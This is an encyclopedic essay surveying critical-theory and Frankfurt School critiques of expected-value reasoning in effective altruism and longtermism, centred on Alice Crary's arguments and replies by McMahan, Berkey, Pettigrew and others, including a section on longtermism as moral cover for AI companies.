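# Critical-theory critiques of expected-value reasoning in effective altruism and AI risk

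## What is being criticised, and what critical theory is

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with given resources. It began in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, took its name in 2011, and has since directed large sums to global health, animal welfare and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many effective altruists, and many researchers who study those dangers, compare actions by multiplying how good each possible outcome would be by how likely it is. Since the mid-2010s, critics, most of them philosophers, have objected to this method. They draw, some more directly than others, on critical theory, a tradition of social philosophy that took shape in Frankfurt in the 1930s. They think the method repeats an older, technocratic way of thinking, which they variously trace to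 welfare economics and capitalism, to eugenics, and to Cold War strategic analysis.

### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability. If an action *a* can lead to *n* different outcomes, and outcome *i* has value vᵢ and probability pᵢ, then:

EV(a) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Expected-value reasoning means choosing the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can pay for only one of two programmes. One is certain to save 10 lives, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and a 99% chance of saving nobody. If value is the number of lives saved, the sure programme has an expected value of 1 × 10 = 10, and the gamble has an expected value of (0.01 × 2,000) + (0.99 × 0) = 20. A donor who reasons by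 expected value therefore takes the gamble, knowing that it will almost certainly save no one. The 20 is an average. If a great many donors took gambles like this one, they would save about 20 lives per donor, though nearly all of them would save none.

Decision theorists have axioms that support a closely related rule, maximising expected utility. Anyone who uses the formula still has to supply a probability for every outcome and a single numerical scale for valuing outcomes of very different kinds.

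### From comparing charities to the far future

EA began with charity evaluators such as GiveWell and Giving What We Can. The *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* says they look for the charities that will do the most good "in expectation" with the money donated. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan explains how the comparison works in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. MacAskill measures benefit roughly in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a unit used by welfare economists in which a year in full health counts as 1. A year with untreated AIDS counts as 0.5, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs as 0.9, and a year of blindness as 0.4. Giving the drugs to a 40-year-old patient raises the quality of five years by 0.4 and adds five more years at 0.9, for a total of 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 raises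 the quality of 50 years by 0.6, for a total of 30 QALYs, more than four times the benefit of the drugs.

MacAskill then asks what difference a particular person's choice makes. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a career, but without that doctor, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved most of the same people. A financier who gives $50,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for every $3,400 will save about 580 people who would otherwise have died. MacAskill later stopped recommending the parts of banking that he thinks do direct harm. Srinivasan also reports a case that uses probabilities explicitly, in which an Oxford student wanted to know whether to go into politics. MacAskill put the chance that a politically ambitious student on the same degree course would become a Member of Parliament at one in thirty, combined it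 with a conservative estimate of the resources an average member controls, and calculated that the attempt had a marginal expected value of £8 million.

The same formula produces very different priorities once it includes everyone who might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had introduced the term existential risk in 2002. It means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a civilisation that survived for ever under an unshakeable tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe too. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom worked out what a small reduction in such a risk would be worth. The calculation has three steps:

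1. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ possible future lives.
2. Suppose that some action lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. As a probability, that is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸.
3. Multiply the two: 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸. The expected value of the action is a hundred million lives.

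Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives is the cautious one. An estimate that assumes interstellar travel and the uploading of human minds to computers is 10⁵² lives. Both versions of the argument assume that a future life is worth as much as a present one and that a life that never begins is a loss. In population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with how many people there should be, the contrary view is called the "intuition of neutrality". Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, explains it as the thought that what matters morally is how well people's lives go, not how many people there are.

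*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, estimates that GiveWell's top charities save 0.025 lives per $100, or one life per $4,000. At that price, saving a hundred million lives would cost $400 billion. By this reckoning, a donor who could buy Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk for less than that would do more good than by paying for mosquito nets. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same comparison using Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. A reduction in risk of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ per $100 would then do as much good as the best charities, and it would be worth spending the entire annual output of the United States to lower existential risk by half a trillionth of one per cent.

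Longtermism, in its weak form, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that this is the overriding priority, because the expected effects of present actions on the far future greatly outweigh their effects on the near future. A weak longtermist can fund both mosquito nets and pandemic research without permanently ranking one above the other, while a strong longtermist who funds the nets needs to believe that they do at least as much for the distant future as anything else the money could buy.

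The argument moves from charities to the far future, but that order doesn't fit the dates well. Bostrom published an early version of the case for focusing on the far future, *Astronomical Waste*, in 2003, eight years before effective altruism had a name. Crary still called longtermism an outgrowth of EA in the 2023 essay, but puts longtermism first in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026).

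Longtermists rank AI, together with engineered pathogens, among the most likely causes of an existential catastrophe. They worry mainly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. AI has since moved close to the centre of the effective altruism (EA) movement. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, reports that some people now regard EA as a legacy movement that will fade as AI safety grows. He urges effective altruists to take up the wider mission of making the transition to a society with artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI that matches people in all or most domains.

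### Critical theory and instrumental reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) distinguishes several senses of "critical theory". In the narrow sense, it is the work of the Frankfurt School, a loose succession of thinkers connected with the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, including Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno, Herbert Marcuse and, in the next generation, Jürgen Habermas. In a broader sense, it also includes feminist theory, critical race theory, postcolonial theory and other thought tied to emancipatory movements. These share an interest in how ways of thinking sustain domination and how they might change. Most of EA's critics are critical theorists in the broader sense. Crary cites Frankfurt theorists but also relies on feminist and anti-colonial writers and on a group of mid-century Oxford philosophers that included Iris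 Murdoch and Philippa Foot.

Horkheimer named the tradition in his 1937 essay "Traditional and Critical Theory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* describes traditional theory as a set of logically connected propositions that agree with the facts, modelled on Descartes' method. Traditional theorists do not notice that society, and especially its economy, shapes their work. Critical theory studies that society, including the theorist's own place in it, in order to end avoidable suffering. A critical theorist examining a method of calculation will therefore ask in what kind of society the method is useful, as well as whether the calculations are correct.

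The idea that matters most for the dispute over expected value comes from a later book, Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), which contrasts two conceptions of reason. On the older conception, objective reason, which Horkheimer finds in Plato, Aristotle, the scholastics and the German idealists, reason can judge ends. The world has an order, a person's life is reasonable to the degree that it harmonises with that order, and the greatest good is a proper subject of rational inquiry. On the newer conception, subjective reason, reasoning concerns only whether procedures suit purposes that people more or less take for granted. Horkheimer describes subjective reason in terms close to the formula above, as ultimately the "ability to calculate probabilities" and so to match the right means to a given end. The German edition is titled *On the Critique of Instrumental Reason*, and instrumental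 reason is the name that has lasted.

For Horkheimer, objective reason had always included fitting means to ends, but only as a limited part of something larger. He objected to treating that part as the whole. When people do so, justice, equality, happiness and tolerance remain as aims, but nobody can give a reason for preferring them to their opposites. Saying that justice is better than injustice comes to sound as empty as saying that red is more beautiful than blue. Horkheimer concluded that if a powerful economic group finds it useful to set up a dictatorship and has a good chance of success, the only objection on instrumental grounds is that the attempt might damage the group's own interests.

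The values vᵢ in the expected-value formula are likewise inputs. Someone has to supply them before the formula can rank actions, and different values would yield a different ranking. Horkheimer, however, was writing more than sixty years before EA, and he tied subjective reason to the self-preservation of the individual or of the community on which the individual depends. Effective altruists aim at the good of strangers, so a critic who applies the term to them has to use it more broadly than Horkheimer did.

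### What "technocratic" and "ideological" mean

Technocracy means treating political questions as technical ones for experts to settle. Habermas developed the idea in his 1968 essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, which Oraldi reconstructs in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory* (2023). Habermas distinguishes two kinds of human activity. "Work" is the search for the right means to a given end, and its results show whether it has succeeded. "Interaction" is communication in which people try to understand one another and treat one another as ends. Figuring out how to build a bridge that will carry a given load is work, but whether the town should have a bridge at all, and whose houses should make way for it, are questions the people concerned have to talk through, which is interaction. Habermas uses the term "technocratic consciousness" for the state of mind in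 which people no longer see this difference. They treat ethical and political problems as technical ones and judge solutions only by their efficiency. Habermas argued that as governments devote themselves to keeping the economic system running, fewer questions come up for public debate, and science and technology themselves come to make the arrangement look legitimate.

Critical theorists call a belief ideological when they explain its success by the social arrangements it serves and not by its merits. This sense is narrower than the everyday one, in which an ideology is any system of political beliefs. Such an explanation is called an ideology critique. Habermas considered technocratic consciousness ideological because it conceals class interests and prevents reflection on the foundations of society. He also thought it unusually hard to dislodge because, unlike most ideologies, it offers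 no picture of the good life for opponents to dispute. Calling a belief ideological does not imply bad faith. Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, grants that many effective altruists are sincere but still describes the movement as a case of moral corruption.

### Three separate charges

Critics of expected-value reasoning in EA make three different accusations, often in the same essay and sometimes in the same paragraph.

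One criticism is that expected-value calculation misdescribes morality. Srinivasan imagines someone who can spend a few hours either consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity. An effective altruist might allow the visit, provided that the visitor does enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks even this is a mistake, because the reason to stay is that a friend is in distress, regardless of how much good the visitor does elsewhere. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote of "the point of view of the universe", and Srinivasan doubts that people can conduct their ethical lives from it. Crary adds that an abstract standpoint hides injustice from whoever adopts it. If this philosophical criticism is sound, it would apply even to an effective altruist with no money or influence.

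Another accusation is that the calculation serves powerful institutions. Crary argued in 2021 that EA owes its success mainly to how well it fits political and economic institutions that cause some of the suffering it tries to relieve. In 2023, Crary wrote that groups affiliated with the movement were directing more than $400 million a year. Supporting this accusation requires empirical evidence about who pays, which projects gain or lose, and what drops out of public discussion. Srinivasan made a similar complaint in 2015, but conceded that EA's principles do not exclude support for an anti-capitalist revolution if it would do the most good. The obstacle is practical, because somebody would have to put a value and a probability on a society unrecognisably different from the present one.

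The remaining accusation is that expected-value reasoning, or the movement that relies on it, comes from a tainted source. Critics give at least three separate histories. In essays from 2021 and 2023, Crary connects EA with welfare economics and capitalism, and in a 2026 talk adds that longtermism descends from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres go further back. In a 2024 paper quoted in New Humanist, they call seven ideologies, including EA and longtermism, "direct descendants of first-wave eugenics". Another history runs through the Cold War and the RAND Corporation, the research organisation that advised the American military. Crary does not mention the Cold War in the two essays or the talk. These claims need support from historical documents,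 and a further argument that the origin of an idea bears on whether anyone should use it now.

### A short timeline

The criticism has followed the movement's own shift of interest, from charities to the far future and then to AI companies.

- September 2015: Srinivasan's review appears in the *London Review of Books*. Its main subject is charity comparison, but it also describes a conference held that summer at Google's headquarters, where existential risk dominated much of the discussion.
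- June 2020: Crary (2020), in *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, a talk for Oxford Public Philosophy, advises the young philosopher not to become an effective altruist. The talk grew out of a meeting on animal law and policy in Miami.
- 2021: Crary publishes *Against 'Effective Altruism'* in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, with animal charities as the main example.
- November 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, one of the movement's biggest funders, declares bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had taken up a high-earning career in order to give after meeting MacAskill in 2012.
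- 2023: Crary's second essay in *Radical Philosophy* turns to longtermism. In the same year Oxford University Press publishes *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a collection of critical essays that Crary edited with Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen.
- April 2024: Gebru and Torres publish their paper on the seven ideologies, for which they coin the acronym TESCREAL.
- October 2025: MacAskill publishes the case for centring EA on the transition to a society with AGI.
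- April 2026: Crary speaks at a public event in Delft and brings all three charges together. The principal target is now the AI industry, whose leaders, on Crary's account, use longtermism to present the race to build AGI as philanthropy.

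## Alice Crary: abstract calculation cannot see injustice

At the Miami meeting in February 2020, sanctuary managers and directors of animal charities said that donors who followed effective altruist ratings had stopped funding them, or had made it clear that funding depended on changing what they did. Alice Crary, who teaches philosophy at the New School for Social Research in New York, left convinced that effective altruism needed a thorough philosophical and political critique, and has been developing one since. She begins by criticising the movement's metrics and goes on to make a claim about moral judgement which, if correct, means that effective altruists can't fix the problem by measuring more things.

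### What the metrics miss

Consequentialists hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences, and that can be a large political action such as a strike or a forty-year campaign. But the evidence that effective altruists trust most comes from randomised controlled trials. Researchers can test deworming pills this way, by giving them to randomly chosen schools and comparing those schools with the rest, but they can't randomly assign land reform to countries. An evaluator who trusts trials above other evidence will therefore keep recommending pills. Critics call this tendency "measurability bias", and the complaint as a whole the institutional critique. The economist Angus Deaton and the political scientist Emily Clough made early versions of it, fearing that such giving hides the political causes of poverty and weakens the institutions that could deal with them.

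Crary's example in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* is Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA organisation that rates animal charities for donors. In 2019 nine charities held its highest or second-highest rating, and at least eight worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions for animals within industrial agriculture. The other two, the Good Food Institute and the Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, aimed more at changing the system. The evaluators explained on their website that they favoured farmed animals because 3,400 of them die for every dog or cat put down in a shelter, yet groups that help them get a small fraction of donations. They also said they were more confident in their assessments of the short-term effects of welfare reforms than in those of the long-term effects of attempts at systemic change.

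Crary sees that difference in confidence as an example of the bias. A meat company can improve its cages and otherwise carry on as before, so the ratings may help stabilise the industry that causes the suffering. Groups whose results don't show up in such assessments lose out. Crary's examples include vegan organisers who work through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods of the United States, activists opposing the spread of factory farms in the Global South, and animal sanctuaries.

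The figures support this only weakly. They cover nine organisations in a single year, and we can't tell whether six out of eight is a high share without knowing how many groups of each kind the evaluators looked at. Crary doesn't claim to know how the reforms will turn out. They can certainly reduce pain, and they might hasten the end of factory farming or help to perpetuate it. EA has also brought animals much new money and attention. *The Poverty of Effective Altruism*, a review of Crary's co-edited collection in Oxford Public Philosophy, admits that it might seem counterintuitive to attack the movement where it looks strongest.

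### Whether effective altruists can pay for reform

In "Activism", a 2018 chapter that Crary discusses, Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer accept that EA has relied too heavily on quantifiable evidence, which they regard as a failure to follow its principles. They argue that effective altruists should take seriously what coordinated action contributes within and across social movements, and should use history and social, political and economic theory to assess it.

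Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, argues that no version of the institutional critique is both plausible and incompatible with EA's core commitments. An expected-value calculation can favour a gamble over a sure thing, so a campaign that will probably fail may still be worth funding. Berkey points out that effective altruists already back projects that are unlikely to succeed when they fund work on existential risk. He allows that, depending on the evidence, they may all have most reason to work for institutional change.

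Berkey finds it implausible that reasons of justice are so weighty that people should work for reform even when it has almost no chance of success, as a critic could reply. A reason to join an effort normally gets weaker as its prospects get worse. Berkey also doesn't think that respect for today's poor can require people to work for such reform. Global reform takes so long that many of the people it helps will be living later, while today's poor go without help that would almost certainly have reached them.

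McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, answers Srinivasan's related complaint that effective altruists treat the individual as the only proper object of moral theory and assume that everybody else will carry on as usual. McMahan thinks they are right to do so, because an individual is neither a community nor a state and has to decide what to do in light of what other people will in fact do. He compares condemning someone who relieves poverty for not reforming the world economy to condemning a doctor who treats the victims of a war for not eliminating the causes of war.

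McMahan is scathing about EA's philosophical critics but thinks the economists have a case. Aid organisations can undermine states that would have done more good. They can also keep discontent low enough for a dictator to stay in power, and by paying for services they leave the dictator more money for soldiers and weapons. These are bad consequences, so anyone calculating the effects of aid has to count them.

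In the 2020 talk, Crary said that effective altruists' replies to the institutional critique hit their mark, and the 2021 essay, *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, calls them valid "to some extent". Crary goes further than some other commentators and wants a criticism that effective altruists can't absorb by improving their methods. Brian Leiter, linking to the essay on the blog Leiter Reports, thought the institutional critique was the decisive one. Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, advises critics to leave EA's core principles alone and look at its working assumptions, such as the assumption that money achieves less as more of it goes to one cause.

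### Values that a neutral observer misses

To decide which use of money does the *most* good, a person has to compare outcomes for friends, strangers and animals while setting aside attachments. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Crary argues that people who judge this way deprive themselves of what they need to recognise what matters morally, and end up reading into the situation the moral position they already favour.

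The argument relies on a view of value that Crary finds in Iris Murdoch, Philippa Foot and Elizabeth Anscombe, who were at Oxford during and after the Second World War. On this view, values are real features of the world, but seeing them takes a certain sensitivity. For example, the same remark can humiliate one person and amuse another, and no list of neutral facts about tone and wording will pick out all and only the humiliating remarks. People who know what shame is and understand the speakers' relationship can still be right or wrong about whether a new remark is humiliating. Putting aside everything they had learned from shame wouldn't make them more objective, because they would no longer be able to see the humiliation.

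This differs from Bernard Williams's argument in the 1970s that utilitarianism alienates people from their own projects and attachments. Srinivasan makes a point similar to Williams's about MacAskill's visit to a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, an injury usually caused by childbirth. MacAskill hugged some of the patients but later gave to other charities, because he thought it was arbitrary that he had seen this problem up close and not another. Srinivasan replies that people's families and friends are just as arbitrary, and that such ties can become morally important once they are part of a life.

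McMahan replies to the appeal to attachments that if having a life and projects of my own excuses me from saving a stranger, it should also excuse me from the duty not to kill a stranger whose death would matter just as much to my projects. This works against people who want some relief from morality's demands, but Crary doesn't want relief. She claims only that the impartial observer is mistaken about what morality demands. Another of McMahan's points applies more directly to her view. Slave-drivers acted in line with what most people of their time believed, and most people ridiculed the early abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage. People can confidently share a moral sensibility that is badly wrong, and sometimes it takes an argument to correct it.

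Crary also draws on Foot to challenge the idea of a highest expected value. Benevolence, which aims at other people's well-being, is one virtue among several, and it can conflict with justice, which aims at giving people what they are owed. Suppose an employer owes back pay to a hundred workers but could save more lives by sending the money to a malaria charity. If justice requires paying the workers and the employer does so, a consequentialist will still ask whether the result is worse. Crary holds that there is no standpoint outside morality from which to ask this. Because the employer did what was right, the result is the morally best one, and "most good" does not refer to any further quantity.

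That leaves more of charity evaluation intact than it seems to. Crary agrees that acting rightly often means acting for the well-being of others, and that in those cases it makes sense to speak of good states of affairs. A donor who owes nothing to either of two charities seems to be in such a case, and can reasonably ask which would help more. Crary could answer that few rich donors are in that position. The essay cites feminist and ecological writers who hold that the wealth of the global North depends on treating nature, women's unpaid work and the care work of marginalised people as free resources. If they are right, much giving is closer to repaying a debt than to doing a favour. Foot's theory of the virtues can't settle whether they are right, because that is a question of economic history.

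Richard Pettigrew's review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a collection edited by Carol J. Adams, Alice Crary, and Lori Gruen, defends comparing different ways of helping. Adams writes in the collection that Singer was obviously right to pay for the care of his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease, though Singer later said this was probably not the best use of the money. Pettigrew calculates that care at £800 a week would cost about £200,000 over five years, which by effective altruists' estimates would prevent the deaths of fifty children. He thinks paying for the care may well have been permissible, but argues that people who sympathize with everyone who suffers have to choose whom to help and need some method for choosing. He describes many effective altruists as taking a view from everywhere, rather than the view from nowhere that Adams complains of.

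### The composite critique and the Frankfurt School

The argument that Crary cares most about joins the two complaints. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. People who want to describe a social situation accurately have to use concepts such as exploitation or oppression, which evaluate as well as describe.
2. To apply these concepts well, they need an engaged sense of what matters, informed by history and by the experience of those who suffer.
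3. Effective altruists judge from an abstract standpoint that excludes this sense.
4. Effective altruists therefore can't reliably assess social situations, or the efforts of movements to change them.

If this is right, better metrics wouldn't correct effective altruists' preference for small interventions, since the people using them would still lack the capacities that social judgement requires. Crary says that effective altruists concentrate on such interventions because their picture of morality looks plausible only there. In a debate with Singer hosted by Open to Debate, Crary (2024) said more bluntly that effective altruists dismiss justice movements as ineffective but lack the resources to make that assessment.

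Crary cites the Frankfurt School to support the idea that nobody can describe society from a neutral position. She refers to the "positivist dispute" of the 1960s, in which Adorno and Habermas argued with Karl Popper and Hans Albert about whether social scientists can keep facts and values apart. She also refers to *Freedom's Right* by Axel Honneth, a later Frankfurt philosopher who judges modern institutions by the ideal of freedom that they claim to serve. She doesn't discuss either reference in detail, and both appear in the notes, beside works by the philosopher Peter Winch and the anthropologist Veena Das. Her argument relies at least as much on feminist and anti-racist writers, from whom she takes the idea that social arrangements can look free and equal to an elite that mistakes its own viewpoint for a universal one.

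Crary also borrows the critique of instrumental reason. In 2020 she cited Habermas, and Horkheimer and Adorno, for the view that economic ways of thinking have spread to things people once valued for other reasons, and now stop people from seeing what social life is like. On this view, EA's talk of efficiency is part of the problem. Srinivasan made a similar point in 2015, writing that MacAskill discusses global inequality in "the proprietary language of the illness".

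The 2021 essay adds that when people treat public life as a matter of efficient means, the outcomes can be "rational only from the standpoint of capital". Crary's example is factory farming, which makes sense as a way to protect and increase meat companies' profits. It also produces about 15% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, breeds antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and pollutes the air and water of people who are already badly off. Crary's note to the quoted phrase cites a 2018 essay by the philosopher Rupert Read and no Frankfurt School author. John Sanbonmatsu's chapter in the 2023 collection draws more on the Frankfurt School.

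An economist would object that these are external costs, which fall on people outside the transaction, and that a proper cost-benefit analysis would include them all. Crary anticipates this and cites research finding that attempts to bring such costs into the market move the damage elsewhere without stopping it. If sound, this research is a good reason to distrust that one remedy, but it doesn't show that people who estimate costs are unable to see them.

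### Must calculation fail, or has it often failed?

Crary thinks calculation has to fail wherever injustice is at stake, whereas Srinivasan thinks it often fails or at least reaches its limits. Srinivasan sees no reason in principle why effective altruists couldn't count justice, dignity or self-determination among their values. But in her view, as they take on more political problems, their estimates become less certain, they fall back on ordinary judgement like everyone else, and their method adds less.

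The doubtful step in the argument is from the claim that evaluators need an engaged view to the claim that they cannot use one. An evaluator who doesn't know what a stall at a local market achieves can ask the people who run it. Pettigrew cites two contributors to the collection, Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima, who explain that campaigns for meat substitutes will probably do nothing for low-income communities of colour in the United States or for people outside the cities in Brazil, because the products cost too much and no shop nearby sells them. Effective altruists should want to know this, and they could include it directly in an estimate. Pettigrew rejects the stronger claim that people inside a community understand it so well that other evidence hardly matters, because the causes of social events are obscure even to the people those events harm.

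Crary replies that someone who says a people is owed its land back is saying that the land is not the donor's to allocate, rather than reporting a large value to enter in a sum. She thinks that effective altruists who really listened to such people would have to give up their guiding principles, and that this is why their efforts at diversity change so little. This is a strong objection to treating expected-value reasoning as a complete guide to action. It is less relevant to the many decisions in which nobody's rights are in question, and even a person who accepts that some things are owed can use estimates to decide how best to hand them over.

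The critics' cases are mostly about effects, which effective altruists try to estimate. Weltman, reviewing the collection for teachers of philosophy, finds it unclear in several chapters whether the writer rejects the aim of effectiveness or just thinks the evaluators got the facts wrong. In his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Richard Yetter Chappell complains that the contributors describe harm to activists who lost out on grants but never compare it with the gains to those the money helped instead. He does single out one chapter as constructive, on India, where many hens still range freely. According to the chapter, campaigns for cage-free eggs there steer conscientious shoppers away from traditional eggs and towards those from slightly better factory farms. If so, the campaigns may do harm, and effective altruists have reason by their own standards to stop funding them.

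Crary would say that Chappell's demand for a comparison assumes what is in dispute. Chappell (2023) does assume it, or comes close, in *Why Not Effective Altruism*, which says that reasonable people may disagree about how to carry out EA but should all share its basic goals. Yet a funder who never calculates still has limited money and more than one movement to support. Engaged observers disagree, and a donor can't tell which of them to believe just by having a developed sensibility. For example, Oxford Public Philosophy published an animal-rights review of the collection, and the reviewer thinks that most of the essays are about who gets the money, not what it pays for. The same reviewer believes that many feminist and anti-racist advocates promote reforms that are bad for animals.

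Crary also says that attempts to change a society's norms are political and unpredictable, and that judging them by their causal effects is therefore confused. This unpredictability makes it hard to assign the probabilities that expected-value reasoning requires. Pettigrew doubts that the evidence determines a single correct probability that a revolution will succeed, and thinks reformers and revolutionaries can rationally assign different ones. Pettigrew adds that longtermists and revolutionaries both recommend slightly raising a tiny chance of an enormously good outcome. In such cases, the result of the calculation depends on the inputs one chooses. It doesn't follow that a movement's effects are irrelevant, and Crary's own warning that welfare reforms may prolong factory farming is a claim about effects.

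The composite critique shows that calculation must fail, but only if readers already accept Foot's view that there is no overall ranking of outcomes from outside morality. Otherwise it supports a weaker conclusion, that effective altruists' methods have tended to undervalue political change and that effective altruists have seldom asked the people affected what they want. Effective altruists themselves have partly conceded this.

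### From charities to the far future

In 2023 Crary applied the same argument to longtermism. To compare futures of different sizes, population ethicists might add up everyone's well-being, take the average, or count only well-being above some threshold, and each method has awkward results. Adding implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Crary thinks these puzzles arise from approaching lives in an abstract, calculating way, and that the correct response is to dissolve them by giving up that approach. On her view, the question whether an additional happy person makes the world better has no abstract answer, so Bostrom's appeal to a hundred million expected lives has no basis.

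This argument is too hasty, because people who never add up anyone's well-being face the same puzzles. A couple may decide not to conceive a child who would live for a few months in agony, and may think they are sparing the child that suffering. They are then treating what a possible child's life would be like as a reason not to conceive, and they need to explain why the prospect of a happy life would not be a reason to conceive. Crary shows that one method makes such questions look technical, but she does not show that the questions would disappear without it.

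Singer, whose work inspired EA, is also sceptical of longtermism and proposes a simpler policy of helping people out of poverty and into education. He argues that if the present is a uniquely important moment in history, this help is as likely as almost anything to push events in the right direction, and if it isn't, the help will still have done good. Crary rejects this proposal too because, although it drops the preoccupation with extinction, it keeps the impartial standpoint. On her view, people who judge from that standpoint can't see the unjust structures that future generations will inherit.

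Crary notes that MacAskill defends a weak version of longtermism in books for the public and a strong version in academic work. Her essay doesn't treat them separately, and she says its argument applies to both. Part of the argument does, because if impartial calculation hides injustice, it does so whether the far future is one priority or the only one that counts. But her charges that longtermists let the number of future people outweigh present suffering, and that their reasoning could justify the deaths of millions, fit the strong version much better.

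Crary's most effective passage is about climate change, and readers can accept it without giving up expected value. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive even fifteen degrees of warming, and Toby Ord calls thirteen degrees a global calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Both rank climate change below AI and engineered pathogens. Yet Ord also thinks that environmental damage could cause political instability, which makes other catastrophes more likely. Crary asks why an indirect route to extinction should make the damage less urgent. In an expected-value calculation it shouldn't, since a probability counts the same however many steps lead to the outcome. Crary suspects that AI looks more pressing because, taken in isolation, it seems like a hazard longtermists can address with the tools they have, while a serious response to climate change would require new values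 and social change that their billionaire donors would find repugnant. Crary may be right, but offers little direct evidence for this claim about motives.

### Moral cover for AI companies

Crary had earlier traced EA to welfare economics and capitalism. In a 2026 talk at Delft, Crary gives a longer history that starts in California with the Extropians, a group of transhumanists. Bostrom joined their email list as a graduate student in the 1990s and began to restate their ideas for analytic philosophers. By 2006 Ord was collaborating with Bostrom at Oxford. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote a blog post about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement took the name, and Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. MacAskill didn't coin the word "longtermism" until 2017, but Crary concludes that longtermism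 itself came before EA, and that Ord and MacAskill left its transhumanist sources out of their books.

The dates support the first point but are weaker evidence of where EA itself came from. Crary's inference that Ord "would have been aware" of the route from Yudkowsky's circle to EA is plausible, but it doesn't document any influence. The account also leaves out GiveWell, which Srinivasan reports was founded by two hedge-fund managers at about the time Ord and MacAskill were starting. EA grew partly out of AI circles and partly out of finance and Singer's writing on famine.

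Crary's main concern in 2026 is how AI companies use longtermism. If trillions of digital descendants could live well in the far future, and AGI is the way to get there, building it safely can seem to matter more than any damage done along the way. Elon Musk has said of a group of businesses that includes an AI company, "They are philanthropy," and has called Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* probably the most important paper ever written. Crary argues that longtermists have given AI leaders a moral reason to prioritize a hypothetical rogue machine over biased algorithms, exploited workers and heavy energy use. Crary also doubts whether language models can become agents at all.

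The same reasoning also supports the opposite policy. Crary mentions that Yudkowsky wants the United States to halt AI research and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike if necessary, a position that gives no moral cover to anyone building AGI. Crary also observes that during Donald Trump's second term AI leaders have moved from warnings about extinction to unqualified enthusiasm. If they can drop the argument and keep building, they needed it less than the charge of moral cover implies. Musk's words are good evidence that one owner found longtermism appealing. To show that the companies depended on it, Crary would have to find decisions that they couldn't have defended without it.

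Crary's history does not include the Cold War. Crary mentions eugenics once, in 2023, describing some longtermists' plans for biological enhancement as reminiscent of it without claiming that the plans descend from it.

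## Reification and instrumental reason: readings closer to the Frankfurt School

Crary cites the Frankfurt School mostly in notes. Other critics rely on it more, and one idea they use, reification, is a little older than the School's own work. Reification means treating human relations and activities as if they were measurable things. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács developed the theory in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). Smulewicz-Zucker (2017), in *The Frankfurt school and the critique of instrumental reason*, identifies Lukács and the sociologist Max Weber as sources for the School's critique.

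### Lukács and the reified mind

Lukács began from Marx's analysis of commodities. When people sell what they make, a relation between them (who worked for whom, and on what terms) appears as a property of the goods, their price. Lukács combined this with Weber's account of how firms, courts and civil services come to depend on predictable procedures. In his account, an employer who wants to calculate output divides the work into uniform operations and times them, and workers find that their own labour has become a quantity they sell by the hour. This habit of calculation spreads well beyond the factory, until people face their society as spectators, as though it ran on laws of nature. Lukács thought the habit comes from the way people live and work, so better philosophy couldn't cure it.

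John Sanbonmatsu applies the concept of reification to EA in "Effective Altruism and the Reified Mind", a chapter in the 2023 collection that Lucchese (2023), in *Book Post*, urged other effective altruists to read. A critic using Lukács's theory would probably start with the QALY. A year of blindness counts as 0.4 wherever it happens and whoever caused it, so blindness caused by a factory's negligence counts the same as blindness that nobody could have prevented. The critic would ask why anyone needs years of life to be comparable in the way that prices are, more than whether 0.4 is the right number.

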